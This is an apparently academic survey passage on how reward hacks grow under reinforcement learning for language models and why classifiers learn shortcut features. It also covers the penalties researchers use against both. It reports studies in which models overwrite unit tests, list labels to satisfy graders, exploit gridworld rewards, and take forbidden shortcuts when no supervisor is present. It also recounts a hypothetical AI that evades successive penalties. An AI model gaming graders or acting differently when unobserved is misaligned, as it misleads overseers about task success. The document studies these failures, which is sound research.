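The two-behaviour model groups correct answers with failures. But a hack that earns the same reward as a correct answer can replace failures without ever replacing correct answers, so we need to analyse its growth relative to each separately.

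Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analysed this competition for a grader that accepts every correct answer and some hacks. Let $p$ now be the probability that the grader accepts an answer and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are hacks. Write $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ for the directions in parameter space that most increase the log-probability of correct answers, hacks and rejected answers. Under smooth gradient ascent, the hacked share grows exactly when

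$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2>0.$$

The term on the right is the hack's own contribution to the gradient, which increases with the hack's share. The term on the left measures the side effect on hacks of changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones. It is positive when those changes also favour hacks over correct answers, and negative when they work against hacks.

If each kind of answer has its own logit and shares nothing with the others, the left term equals −1 and the right term equals $2q$. The hacked share then grows only if hacks already make up more than half of the accepted answers. In the group of sixteen they make up a third, so their share would fall, because each hack is reinforced as strongly as each correct answer but there are twice as many correct answers.

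Neural networks share parameters between prompts, and this can reverse the result. Replacing the tests works on every LeetCode problem, but each problem needs its own solution. Suppose one logit controls the hack on all problems and a separate logit controls the correct answer to each. With the proportions in the group of sixteen, the hack's logit rises faster than any correct answer's once there are three problems, and fifty times faster with a hundred. This simple model exaggerates the difference, because programming skill also carries over between problems. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) therefore argues that sharing parameters between prompts can suppress hacking as well as amplify it.

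Moya and colleagues tested their account on small choice problems in which the policy shared features between contexts. When hacks initially made up 10% of accepted answers, correctness improved throughout. At 30% it improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined from the start. They then trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace digits according to given rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two right and the rest wrong. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of correct answers and hacks. After twenty rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

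Training can be slow to abandon a hack even when correct answers earn a higher reward. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions. When the best action started with a probability of 5%, a worse one with 1% and the third with 94%, training came close to the best policy within 100 iterations. With the 5% and the 1% swapped, training first moved towards the worse action and needed more than 7,000 iterations to get away from it. Once a policy takes one action almost every time, it rarely samples the better one, which slows a hack's decline just as the hack's own rarity slowed its rise.

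### What raises the starting probability

In the two-behaviour model, a hack that starts at 0.9% instead of 0.09% reaches 50% about nine times sooner. Anything that makes the first hacks more likely can therefore determine whether hacking appears during a training run of ordinary length.

Fine-tuning on examples of a hack raises its probability much faster than reinforcement learning does when the hack is rare. The model doesn't have to sample the hack first, because the example is already in the data, so the gradient on the logit is $1-p$ instead of $p(1-p)$. For a hack with probability $p=0.0009$, the gradient is about 1,100 times larger. A few examples can therefore have an effect that would take reinforcement learning a very long time to produce. This may be why models in *Countdown-Code* (2026) learned to hack within 100 steps after fine-tuning on data that included some hacks, while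 only two of eight did so without that fine-tuning.

Hints in prompts also help a model find a hack. The LeetCode prompt named the function that would grade the answer, and the digit prompts contained an answer the model could copy.

Sampling more rollouts per prompt or using a more capable model also produces hacks sooner. If each rollout has a 0.09% chance of being a hack, sixteen rollouts for a prompt include at least one about 1.4% of the time, and sixty-four do so about 5.6% of the time. In SimHack's runs, hacking did start earlier with more rollouts per prompt. A more capable model may also succeed at a hack that a weaker one attempts and gets wrong, as in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), where early hacks failed and working ones appeared only after a period of honest solving.

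*Wrong the Same Way* describes a disagreement over whether reinforcement learning tolerates grading errors, with any hacking coming from the base model, or actively amplifies hacking. The growth model is compatible with both accounts, because the base model sets the starting probability of a hack and training multiplies it. A grader that accepts a random fifth of all wrong answers shrinks the advantage of correct answers without favouring any particular mistake, whereas a grader that always accepts the same mistake can cause the model to converge on it.

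*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) offers some evidence that reinforcement learning amplifies reward hacks. Models in the study had to infer a general rule from examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Reasoning models trained with automatically checked rewards, including GPT-5 and Olmo3, often listed each train's label instead, which satisfied the grader. Models without such training, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, did not. The two groups also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

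### Why hard tasks favour hacks

Suppose the grader always accepts the hack and honest attempts succeed with probability $s$. The reward gap $\Delta R$ is then $1-s$, so the hack grows nine times as fast on problems where honest attempts succeed 10% of the time as on problems where they succeed 90% of the time.

A problem's difficulty also affects which behaviour the policy finds first. If the policy solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts but hacks it once in 1,000, it will produce about ten hacks for every solution during training. Hacking a harder problem often takes no more effort, because disabling a test is equally easy whatever the test checks.

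Experiments on finished models suggest that models hack more often on harder tasks, even without further training. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gave five models the puzzles Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and 15-Puzzle at five levels of difficulty, with the same kinds of loophole at every level. For most models and puzzles, the hack rate rose with each increase in difficulty. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) kept the loopholes fixed and increased the honest work required from a median of 12 tool calls to 23. None of its thirteen models hacked less on the harder versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to 1.8% and Claude Opus 4.5 from 0% to 1.2%, although neither change is statistically significant on its own.

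*Coding or Cheating?* found a similar pattern in software repair. More of the eight models tended to try cheating on the tasks where their rewards varied most. High variation is a sign that a task is at the edge of what the models can do. The two tasks on which no model tried to cheat were among those with the least variation.

Difficulty may also matter within a single attempt. *Breaking Bad* (2026) measured internal activations associated with a task going badly. These activations rose in a Qwen model before it hacked coding tasks with contradictory tests. They also rose on programming problems with a forbidden function that returned the answer, but that result rests on only five hacking runs.

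The order of training problems also affects hacking. In SimHack's experiments, moving from easy problems to hard ones made hacking worse, perhaps because it put the problems where hacks had the least competition from honest solutions one after another. Using SimHack's predictions to order the problems and identify risky prompts delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6% and improved task performance.

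### Hacking in gridworlds from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters

If hacks spread because the policy finds them before anything better, better exploration might prevent them. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested this idea on text versions of small grid puzzles. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. In two of the puzzles, the proxy (their *observed reward*) differed from the true reward (their *hidden reward*).

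In Boat Race, the policy should complete laps of a track, but it receives observed reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction. Policies of every size learned to step onto one arrow tile and back again. For the policies with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the observed reward settled at about +22 and the hidden reward near 0. Completing laps would have given a hidden reward of about 50.

In Absent Supervisor, the agent can take a shortcut across a tile. The observed reward penalises this only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden reward always penalises it. The 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about +40 and a hidden reward of about +25, a gap of about 15 points. The gap was about the same in two of the three runs of the 7-billion-parameter model.

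Çağatan and Zhao attribute these results to a failure of exploration. The models could read the grid well enough to head straight for nearby reward, so they settled on a strategy before trying the safe one. Several changes to training failed to prevent this:

- *Finer credit assignment*: an algorithm called GiGPO compares individual moves made from the same position, instead of whole attempts. Its policies converged in the same way.
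- *Exploration prompts*: the models explored more at first, but took the shortcut once they had come across it.
- *A longer history*: showing the model its last ten moves instead of two made no difference.
- *Entropy regularisation*: this adds a bonus for keeping the policy's choices random. A coefficient of 0.01 had no effect on the hacks, and 0.1 made the output incoherent.

Poor exploration may be only part of the explanation, because none of these changes alters which behaviour scores best. When the supervisor is absent, the shortcut earns more observed reward, so a policy that had tried every route would still return to it. In Boat Race, even if the smaller models had sampled a full lap, it would have earned only slightly more than the exploit of stepping back and forth. The much larger Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps without this training and earned an observed reward of about 24,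 compared with 22 for the exploit.

A third puzzle, Island Navigation, shows that training can settle on a bad behaviour that isn't a reward hack. Its observed reward matches the intended goal, but the smaller models learned to walk into the water. This ended the episode early and lost fewer points than wandering until time ran out, so it scored better than their average behaviour, though still badly. One run of a 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal instead, with a nearly perfect score, but the other runs of that size did not do so reliably.

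The evidence on scale is weakest for the largest model, which has 14 billion parameters, because the budget ran out before its runs on the two hacking puzzles had converged. All four models scored near the minimum on both rewards before training, so the gap between them appeared during training. But a model that fails a task altogether cannot show such a gap, so the low starting scores do not rule out a tendency to hack that existed before training.

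### Reinforcing hacks without wanting reward

Everything so far depends on the claim that updates reinforce whatever the grader accepts. The claim that the model comes to want reward, in the sense of representing it and choosing actions to get it, goes further. The growth model does not need this second claim, because the hack takes over even though the policy is a single number with no representation of reward. The training software applies the reward only after the rollout ends, and the policy need not receive it as an input.

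The gridworld prompts showed the grid and the available moves but did not describe the goal or the reward. Çağatan and Zhao attribute their results to a strong prior towards maximising reward, but a habit of stepping towards conspicuous nearby tiles would produce the same curves once training reinforced it. Telling these explanations apart would take a different test, such as informing a trained model that the scoring rule has changed and checking whether it changes its behaviour to match.

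### Changes in the direction of the update

Hacking also leaves a trace in the parameters. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt. For each weight matrix, they took the total change since the start of training, $W_t-W_0$, and found the output direction that accounted for the largest part of it. They compared this direction at steps 20 and 80, using a similarity score that equals 1 if the direction has not changed.

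In a run without hacking, the average similarity was around 0.8 for nearly every type of matrix. In a run with hacking, it was about 0.2 lower, and in the worst layers it sometimes fell below 0.1. Deng and colleagues conclude that hacking emerges when training drifts from a stable direction of learning.

The drift could equally be a result of hacks becoming more common, rather than the cause. In Moya and colleagues' notation, the reward gradient is $p\,[(1-q)s_G+q\,s_H]$, where $s_G$ is the direction that favours correct answers and $s_H$ is the direction that favours hacks. As the hacked share $q$ rises, the gradient turns towards $s_H$, whatever made the hacks more common. The timing doesn't show which explanation is right, because the proxy reward in the ordinary run approached 0.9 within about 50 steps, between the two points that Deng and colleagues compared.

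Their intervention is more informative. They first ran a few steps of supervised training on clean data and collected the top $K$ output directions of the resulting change in a matrix $U$. During reinforcement learning they replaced each gradient $G$ with

$$G^{\parallel}=U\Lambda U^{\top}G,$$

which keeps only the part of the gradient along those directions. The diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ gives more weight to directions that mattered more in the clean training. They compared this projection with ordinary training and with two methods that make training smoother, gradient regularisation and sharpness-aware minimisation. The true reward, measured without the loophole, was as follows:

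| Method | Peak | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.390 | 0.000 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.525 | 0.440 | 0.000 |
| Projection, 1 direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, 5 directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, 10 directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

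When the projection used one direction, the proxy reward did not reach the level associated with hacking within 400 steps. With five or ten directions, hacking did not appear until about step 200. Peak true reward with the projection was at least as high as in ordinary training, so the projection did not simply slow all learning.

This suggests that rapid hacking in this experiment needed directions outside the clean ones. Blocking the directions in which a hack grows would delay it whatever started it, so the result does not show that a change of direction started the hacking. The clean examples also supplied information about correct answers that ordinary training lacked. Projecting onto the same number of random directions would show how much the choice of directions contributed, but Deng and colleagues do not report that comparison. They describe the work as preliminary, and it covers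 one model and one dataset.

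## Shortcut features in supervised learning and the penalties tried against them

Classifiers often learn to rely on a shortcut even when the intended feature alone would always give the right answer. This happens even though shortcuts, unlike reward hacks, do not become more common in the training data as training goes on.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a test case called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. The classifier must tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, while the test images split each kind evenly between the two backgrounds (*Just Train Twice*, 2021). Only about 240 of the 4,795 training images pair a bird with the opposite background, and 56 of those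 show a waterbird on land.

A classifier that ignored the bird and answered "waterbird" whenever it detected water would be right on every matched image and wrong on every mismatched one. Its accuracy would equal the share of matched images, which is 95% in the training mix, 50% in the evenly split test images and 0% in mismatched images alone. A developer who tested it only on images with the training mix would see 95% accuracy and have no reason to suspect a problem.

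*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example of the same problem. A network is trained to tell stars from moons in images where each shape tends to appear in particular places. People sort the images by shape, but a standard network learned to sort them by location. A test set with the same arrangement cannot show which rule the network learned.

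The coding reward was the same for a hack and a correct program, but the proxy objective for the bird classifier favours the intended rule. A classifier that recognised every bird would score 100% on the training images, five points more than one that used only the background. The reason classifiers still learn to rely on the background must therefore be how gradient descent searches for a rule.

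### Simple features before complex ones

One explanation is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of gradient descent to find simple rules first. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of that feature. A feature that separates the classes with one straight cut is simpler than one along which the classes alternate in several bands.

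Shuffling one feature's values among the test examples, so that it no longer predicts the label, shows whether a trained network used that feature. In one dataset, each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph, with a zero always above a car and a one always above a truck. Four kinds of image network learned to classify these images perfectly. Shuffling the digits reduced the networks to guessing, but shuffling the photographs did not change their answers. One of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to classify the photographs without the digits, so the photographs were not too hard to learn.

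In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, one simple feature could predict the label 95% of the time, as with the birds, and several complex features could each predict it every time. Small networks trained on this data relied entirely on the simple feature and reached about 95% accuracy on test data. When the simple feature was removed, the same networks learned the complex ones and reached 100%. An extensive search over training settings did not change the result. On their artificial datasets, neither combining several networks nor training on deliberately perturbed inputs made the networks use the complex features.

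Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the earlier evidence came from partly artificial datasets, where features are easier to define. Applying simplicity bias to Waterbirds also requires assuming that a background is simpler than a bird. Shah and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis about spurious features in general.

### How an easy feature starves a harder one

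*Gradient starvation* explains why a network may stop learning once it has found an easy feature. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones, and Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) developed a fuller theory of it in *Gradient Starvation*.

The cause is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Let $m$ be the network's logit in favour of the correct label for an image. The loss on that image is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and its slope has size $1/(1+e^{m})$, which is the probability the network gives to the wrong label. An image the network already classifies correctly and confidently therefore contributes almost nothing to further learning, whatever feature made the network confident.

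At the start of training, the network gives each label a probability of 0.5, and a hundred images exert a combined push of 50 towards the bird's shape, which is right for all of them. Once the network has made the best use of the background, it gives a probability of 0.95 to the label that matches the background. Each of the 95 matched images now contributes 0.05 and each of the five mismatched ones 0.95, for a total of 9.5. The push towards the bird has fallen by about four-fifths, and half of what remains comes from the five mismatched images. A large network can also reduce its error on those five by memorising their incidental details, which leaves very little push towards learning the bird.

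Pezeshki and colleagues say that one feature starves another if strengthening the first weakens the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens with two coupled features of unequal strength, using a linear approximation that holds for very wide networks. They illustrate it with a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves, so a network can predict every move in the book by following the arrows. They argue that learning the arrows is harmless in itself but removes the incentive to learn chess.

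Their remedy, called *spectral decoupling*, replaces weight decay, a common penalty on the squared size of the parameters, with a penalty on the squared size of the logits, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\hat{y}\rVert^2$. This discourages extreme confidence, so images that the network classifies correctly continue to contribute to learning. In the linear approximation, it also removes the coupling through which learning one feature hinders learning another.

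One test of spectral decoupling used Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in two classes with a quarter of the labels wrong. The digits' colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training set, 80% in a second and only 10% in the test set. Ordinary training reached 23.7% accuracy on the test set, and spectral decoupling reached 68.4%. Training on grey images, which have no colour shortcut, gave 73.0%.

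The penalised network had still learned the colour. On blank coloured images it did as badly as the ordinary network, at 9.4%, but it was less confident, so a digit's shape could override the colour. The standard practice with this dataset is to use the test set to help choose the penalty's size, as Pezeshki and colleagues acknowledge. The results therefore show what a well-chosen penalty can achieve, but a developer without mismatched data would struggle to choose the right size.

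Colored MNIST also differs from Waterbirds in that its shortcut predicts the training labels better than the intended feature does. Colour agrees with those labels 85% of the time on average, while the digit's shape can agree only 75% of the time because some labels are wrong. The proxy objective therefore favours colour even if gradient descent works perfectly.

### Skews that appear even in easy tasks

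In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked whether models would still learn shortcuts if the task were as easy as possible. In their tasks, a straight boundary on the intended feature predicts the label perfectly, so that feature is no more complex than the shortcut. Linear classifiers still learned the shortcut, for two reasons.

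One reason a classifier learns to use the background, called *statistical skew*, is the unequal number of matched and mismatched examples. Each photograph can be reduced to two numbers, one for the bird (+1 for waterbird, −1 for landbird) and one for the background (+1 for water, −1 for land). On the first update, the bird's weight gets a push of 1 and the background's weight gets a push of $0.95-0.05=0.9$, the matched share minus the mismatched share. Later updates depend on the remaining errors, which shrink quickly.

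This case has an exact solution if the loss is $e^{-m}$, which behaves much like cross-entropy, and training follows the gradient smoothly. With a share $p$ of images matched, the background's weight after time $t$ is $\frac12\log\frac{1+2pt}{1+2(1-p)t}$, and the bird's weight is $\frac12\log[(1+2pt)(1+2(1-p)t)]$. For $p=0.95$ this gives:

| Training time | Weight on the bird | Weight on the background | Background as a share of bird |
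|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 62% |
| 100 | 3.83 | 1.43 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 6.08 | 1.47 | 24% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.98 | 1.47 | 11% |

The background's weight never returns to zero. It becomes less important only because the bird's weight keeps growing logarithmically. The classifier still gets every training image right, including the mismatched ones, but at time 100, a mismatched background 2.7 times as strong as those in training would be enough to change its answer.

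The other reason, *geometric skew*, concerns the size of the weights. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent run for long enough tends towards the smallest weights that classify every example with a fixed margin. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that these weights grow with the number of examples, so recognising all 4,795 birds by shape would take larger weights than recognising only the 240 or so mismatched ones. A classifier can keep its weights small by using the background for the matched majority and shape for the rest.

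Let $r$ be the size of the weights needed to fit the mismatched examples alone, divided by the size needed to fit all the examples. If the background is coded as ±1 and the required margin is 1, the background's weight is between $1-2\sqrt{r}$ and $1/r-1$. When $r$ is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6, so reversing the background can lower an image's margin by 1.2. Some images have a margin of only 1, so this can cause them to be misclassified. When the groups are nearly equal and $r$ is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11.

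To isolate the statistical skew in neural networks, researchers made a dataset with two versions of every image, one where the shortcut matched the label and one where it didn't. They then duplicated the matched versions until these outnumbered the mismatched ones ten to one. The duplicates added no new images to classify, so the geometry stayed the same, but networks trained on the duplicated data relied more on the shortcut than networks trained on the original.

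These explanations are compatible. The skews can have an effect even when the background is no simpler than the bird, and a simpler background would add to that effect. But the explanations suggest different remedies. A penalty on logits can reduce gradient starvation without any information about the background, while balancing matched and mismatched images acts on both skews directly. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that a linear classifier in their easy tasks does not rely on the shortcut once both skews are gone.

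### A penalty on correlations that vary

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed a penalty that uses the data to identify the shortcut. Cows might stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another, but the cows look much the same in both. Mixing the two sets discards this information. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) keeps them apart as *environments* and looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every environment.

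That condition is hard to enforce exactly, so the practical version turns it into a penalty. Let $\Phi$ be the network's output and $R^e$ its average loss in environment $e$. The network then minimises

$$\sum_e \left[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\left\lVert\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\right\rVert^2\right].$$

The number $w$ multiplies every output and is fixed at 1. The gradient shows whether a slightly larger or smaller $w$ would reduce the loss in that environment. If it would, the network's predictions are underconfident or overconfident there, and the penalty applies.

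Suppose the bird photographs come from two equally large collections, with 98% of images matched in one and 92% in the other. A background-only classifier fitted to both assigns a probability of 0.95 to the matching label, which is too low for the first collection and too high for the second. Its logit is $\log 19\approx2.94$, so the two gradients are $2.94\times(0.95-0.98)\approx-0.088$ and $2.94\times(0.95-0.92)\approx0.088$. Their squares sum to about 0.016.

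A classifier that uses only the bird's shape, by contrast, is right 90% of the time in both collections. If it assigns a probability of 0.9 to its answers, its penalty is zero. Without a penalty, the background-only classifier has the lower total loss, 0.40 against 0.65. Once $\lambda$ exceeds about 17, every background-only classifier has a higher loss, including the penalty, than the shape classifier. But if 95% of images matched in both collections, the background-only classifier would also have a penalty of zero, and no value of $\lambda$ would make the shape classifier's loss lower.

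On Colored MNIST, Pezeshki and colleagues measured a test accuracy of 67.1% for IRM, close to that of their own method, spectral decoupling. Unlike spectral decoupling, IRM made the network ignore colour. However, it needed the two training sets kept separate, while spectral decoupling worked on the combined data.

### When the invariance penalty fails

The bird example is an easy case for IRM because its background is a single feature. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) allowed the background to vary in $d_e$ dimensions. They assumed normally distributed features and unlimited data from each of $E$ environments. If the image depends linearly on these features and $E$ is greater than $d_e$, the exact version of IRM recovers the best classifier that ignores the background. If $E$ is $d_e$ or less, some classifier that relies on the background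 satisfies the IRM condition perfectly and has a lower loss than the intended one, so the objective favours it.

The reason is that several unstable features can combine into a stable one. Suppose the colour of the water has a strength of 2 as a clue in one collection and 1 in the other, while plants on the shore have strengths of 1 and 2. Each clue varies, but their sum has a strength of 3 in both collections. If the two clues are equally noisy, the best weight for the sum is also the same in both, and IRM cannot distinguish the sum from the shape of the bird. A third collection with different strengths would expose this combination, but real photographs can differ in far more ways than a developer has collections.

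If images depend on the features in a non-linear way, even many environments may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a classifier that uses only the invariant features on nearly all training images but also uses the background on images that are sufficiently different. Its penalty is almost zero because such images hardly occur in training. In a new environment where the background correlations are reversed, it is wrong almost every time. Gradient descent might not find this classifier, but its existence shows that a penalty near zero on the training images does not guarantee accuracy in new environments.

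Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found simple problems on which the practical version misses the natural invariant feature and can do worse in a new environment than ordinary training. It is also very sensitive to which examples are in the sample. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) found that the original implementation worked on Colored MNIST only if the sharp increase in $\lambda$ came at particular points in training. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values, made it much more reliable.

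*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine training methods, including IRM, on seven image datasets. It gave each method the same number of trials to find good settings and repeated the whole comparison three times, training 45,900 networks in total. Carefully tuned ordinary training performed as well as the best alternatives. It also beat the best earlier published results on four of the datasets by 0.8 to 2.0 percentage points, although some of that improvement came from larger networks and more varied training images.

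The comparison shows that $\lambda$ is hard to choose in practice, because a validation set with the same mix as the training data would favour a setting that keeps the shortcut. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings without the test data. Their results are weaker evidence about shortcuts like the one in Waterbirds. By their account, Colored MNIST was the only one of the seven datasets in which the environment changed how images relate to labels. In the others, it mostly changed the style or content of the pictures.

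### Giving rare groups more weight

A developer who already knows that the background is the shortcut does not need to infer it from several environments. The label and the background together divide Waterbirds into four groups. Discarding images until the four groups are the same size is a supervised counterpart of filtering, but the smallest group has only 56 images, so this would leave 224 of the 4,795.

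*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) keeps all the data. It minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss,

$$\min_\theta\max_g\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}[\ell(\theta;x,y)],$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of images in group $g$. A background-only classifier now scores very badly, because it gets two whole groups wrong.

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, an image network, with this objective and with ordinary training. They combined each with either a much stronger penalty on the size of the weights or a much shorter training run. Test accuracy on Waterbirds was as follows, with the average calculated for the training mix:

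| Training method | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standard settings | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Group DRO, standard settings | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Ordinary, strong weight penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Group DRO, strong weight penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 93.2% | 86.0% |

When training stopped early, the ordinary network performed almost like the background-only classifier, which would score 95% and 0%. We would expect this if networks learn the background first. With more training, the ordinary network classified even the smallest group perfectly in the training data but reached only 60.0% on the worst group in the test data. It seems to have memorised many of the rare images instead of learning a rule that worked on new ones.

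Memorisation also limits group DRO. Once a network fits every training image, the loss is close to zero in all four groups, so the worst group provides little signal. Multiplying the loss on rare images has the same weakness, because a large multiple of nearly zero is still small. A strong weight penalty or early stopping prevents the network from memorising everything, so it must find rules that work across groups.

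With ordinary training, the same weight penalty reduced worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3%. Memorising the rare images would have increased the penalty by more than it reduced the average loss, because misclassifying 56 of them barely affects that loss. A general penalty on complexity can therefore strengthen a shortcut if the main objective still gives most weight to the majority.

Sagawa and colleagues found a similar pattern in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour correlates with gender. With a strong weight penalty, group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group to 86.7%, compared with 37.8% for ordinary training. On a task where negation words were the shortcut, early stopping helped BERT, a language model, but the weight penalty did not.

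### Which methods need shortcut labels

Group DRO requires every training image to be labelled with its background as well as the kind of bird. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) tested what happens when only some images have background labels. Accuracy on the mismatched Waterbirds images was 83% with all the labels and about 65% with a method designed for partial labels. Applying group DRO directly to the partial labels gave about 44%, worse than the 60% from ordinary training.

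*Just Train Twice* doesn't use shortcut labels for the training images. It trains one network briefly, then trains a second with extra weight on the images the first misclassified. On Waterbirds, those would be mostly mismatched images, since a briefly trained network relies on the background. The method still uses shortcut labels on a smaller validation set to choose its settings.

The three methods below all have results on CelebA, with ordinary training from the same study for comparison:

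| Method | Shortcut labels needed for training images | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, this method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral decoupling (Pezeshki and colleagues) | None | 40.4% | 83.2% |
| *Just Train Twice* | None | 44.9% | 79.7% |
| Group DRO, stopped early (Sagawa and colleagues) | All | 41.1% | 88.3% |

The figures for *Just Train Twice* are from *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023), which measured the method's average accuracy on the training mix at 87.8%, compared with 95.3% for ordinary training. Spectral decoupling needed a modified penalty with four separately tuned settings. Comparisons across studies are rough because baselines vary. For ordinary training, the 2023 study measured 70.7% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, about ten points higher than Sagawa and colleagues had.

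*Last-layer retraining* needs fewer shortcut labels than group DRO. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson argued in 2022 that it is sufficient for robustness to spurious correlations. A developer trains a network normally, freezes everything except the final layer, and retrains that layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group. Only this set needs shortcut labels. In the two-number model of the birds, half of the balanced images match, so the push on the background's weight is $0.5-0.5=0$, and a new final layer that starts from zero gives the background no weight.

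The method can work only if the frozen layers already represent the bird. This is plausible for a ResNet-50 trained to recognise objects in other photographs. It is less certain for networks like those of Shah and colleagues, whose outputs showed no sign of depending on the complex features, but their shuffling test could not establish whether the hidden layers represented those features.

Balancing the groups also protects only against changes in their proportions. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds, and most existing methods lost a good deal of worst-group accuracy. Last-layer retraining was among the methods that got substantially worse on a similarly altered Colored MNIST. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found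 that a model can do worse on a group that is more complex for it to learn, even when the groups are balanced and there is no obvious shortcut.

Most of these accuracy figures describe small networks, ResNet-50 or BERT, and are now mainly of historical interest. It is less clear how far they carry over to large pretrained models. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) looks for representations that do not depend on the background in models trained on both images and text. For simple classifiers trained on another model's internal features, *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) proposes rescaling those features so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally. A large model may well supply better features for recognising birds, but if the bird and background match in 95% of the images used to train a classifier on those features, the first update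 still changes the background's weight almost as much as the bird's.

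## What a penalty term does to the best available strategy

A penalty lowers the score of one behaviour, and training then favours whatever scores best among the rest. In the earlier group of sixteen LeetCode rollouts, a 3-point penalty for replacing the tests left correct programs with the highest score. But the next-best behaviour may be another hack, in which case training favours a hack that the designers don't know about.

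### The nearest unblocked strategy

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on the AI alignment reference website Arbital, gives the general argument. Suppose designers object to $X$, the best strategy under some objective, and subtract a penalty $P$ that they believe covers everything like $X$. The new optimum may then be $X'$, the strategy most similar to $X$ that does not trigger $P$.

The entry describes an AI system whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that, and it switches to cocaine. They penalise the system for administering any psychoactive drug, so it plans to pay people to administer heroin instead. They penalise that too, and it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. After they add the next penalty, the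 system behaves well for a while, but only because it has not yet thought of another substitute. Good behaviour after a penalty is added is therefore poor evidence that the penalty will work on a more capable system.

In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat used a program called Eurisko to design fleets for a naval wargame. The rules made each fleet hold back some ships as fuel tenders and let damaged ships trade places with them. Eurisko used warships as tenders, so that fresh warships could replace damaged ones. The organisers then slowed the exchange. Lenat reported that the rule changes opened more loopholes than they closed, including one that favoured a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it wouldn't slow the fleet.

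The argument has three preconditions. The search must be able to find substitutes, meaning that whatever led it to $X$ also leads it to similar strategies. The domain must be rich enough that nobody can be sure of having described all the relevant neighbours of $X$. And the designers must not have fully specified what they value in that domain.

Tic-tac-toe is a counterexample because it isn't rich. A designer who penalises playing in the centre can check the other eight squares and confirm that none of them is equivalent to it. Chess is rich, but a program can identify a won game exactly, so its programmers don't need an endless list of patches to specify which positions are good. Even in chess, though, a weak program that kept moving its queen to the right edge of the board might start moving it to the left edge if its programmers forbade the right.

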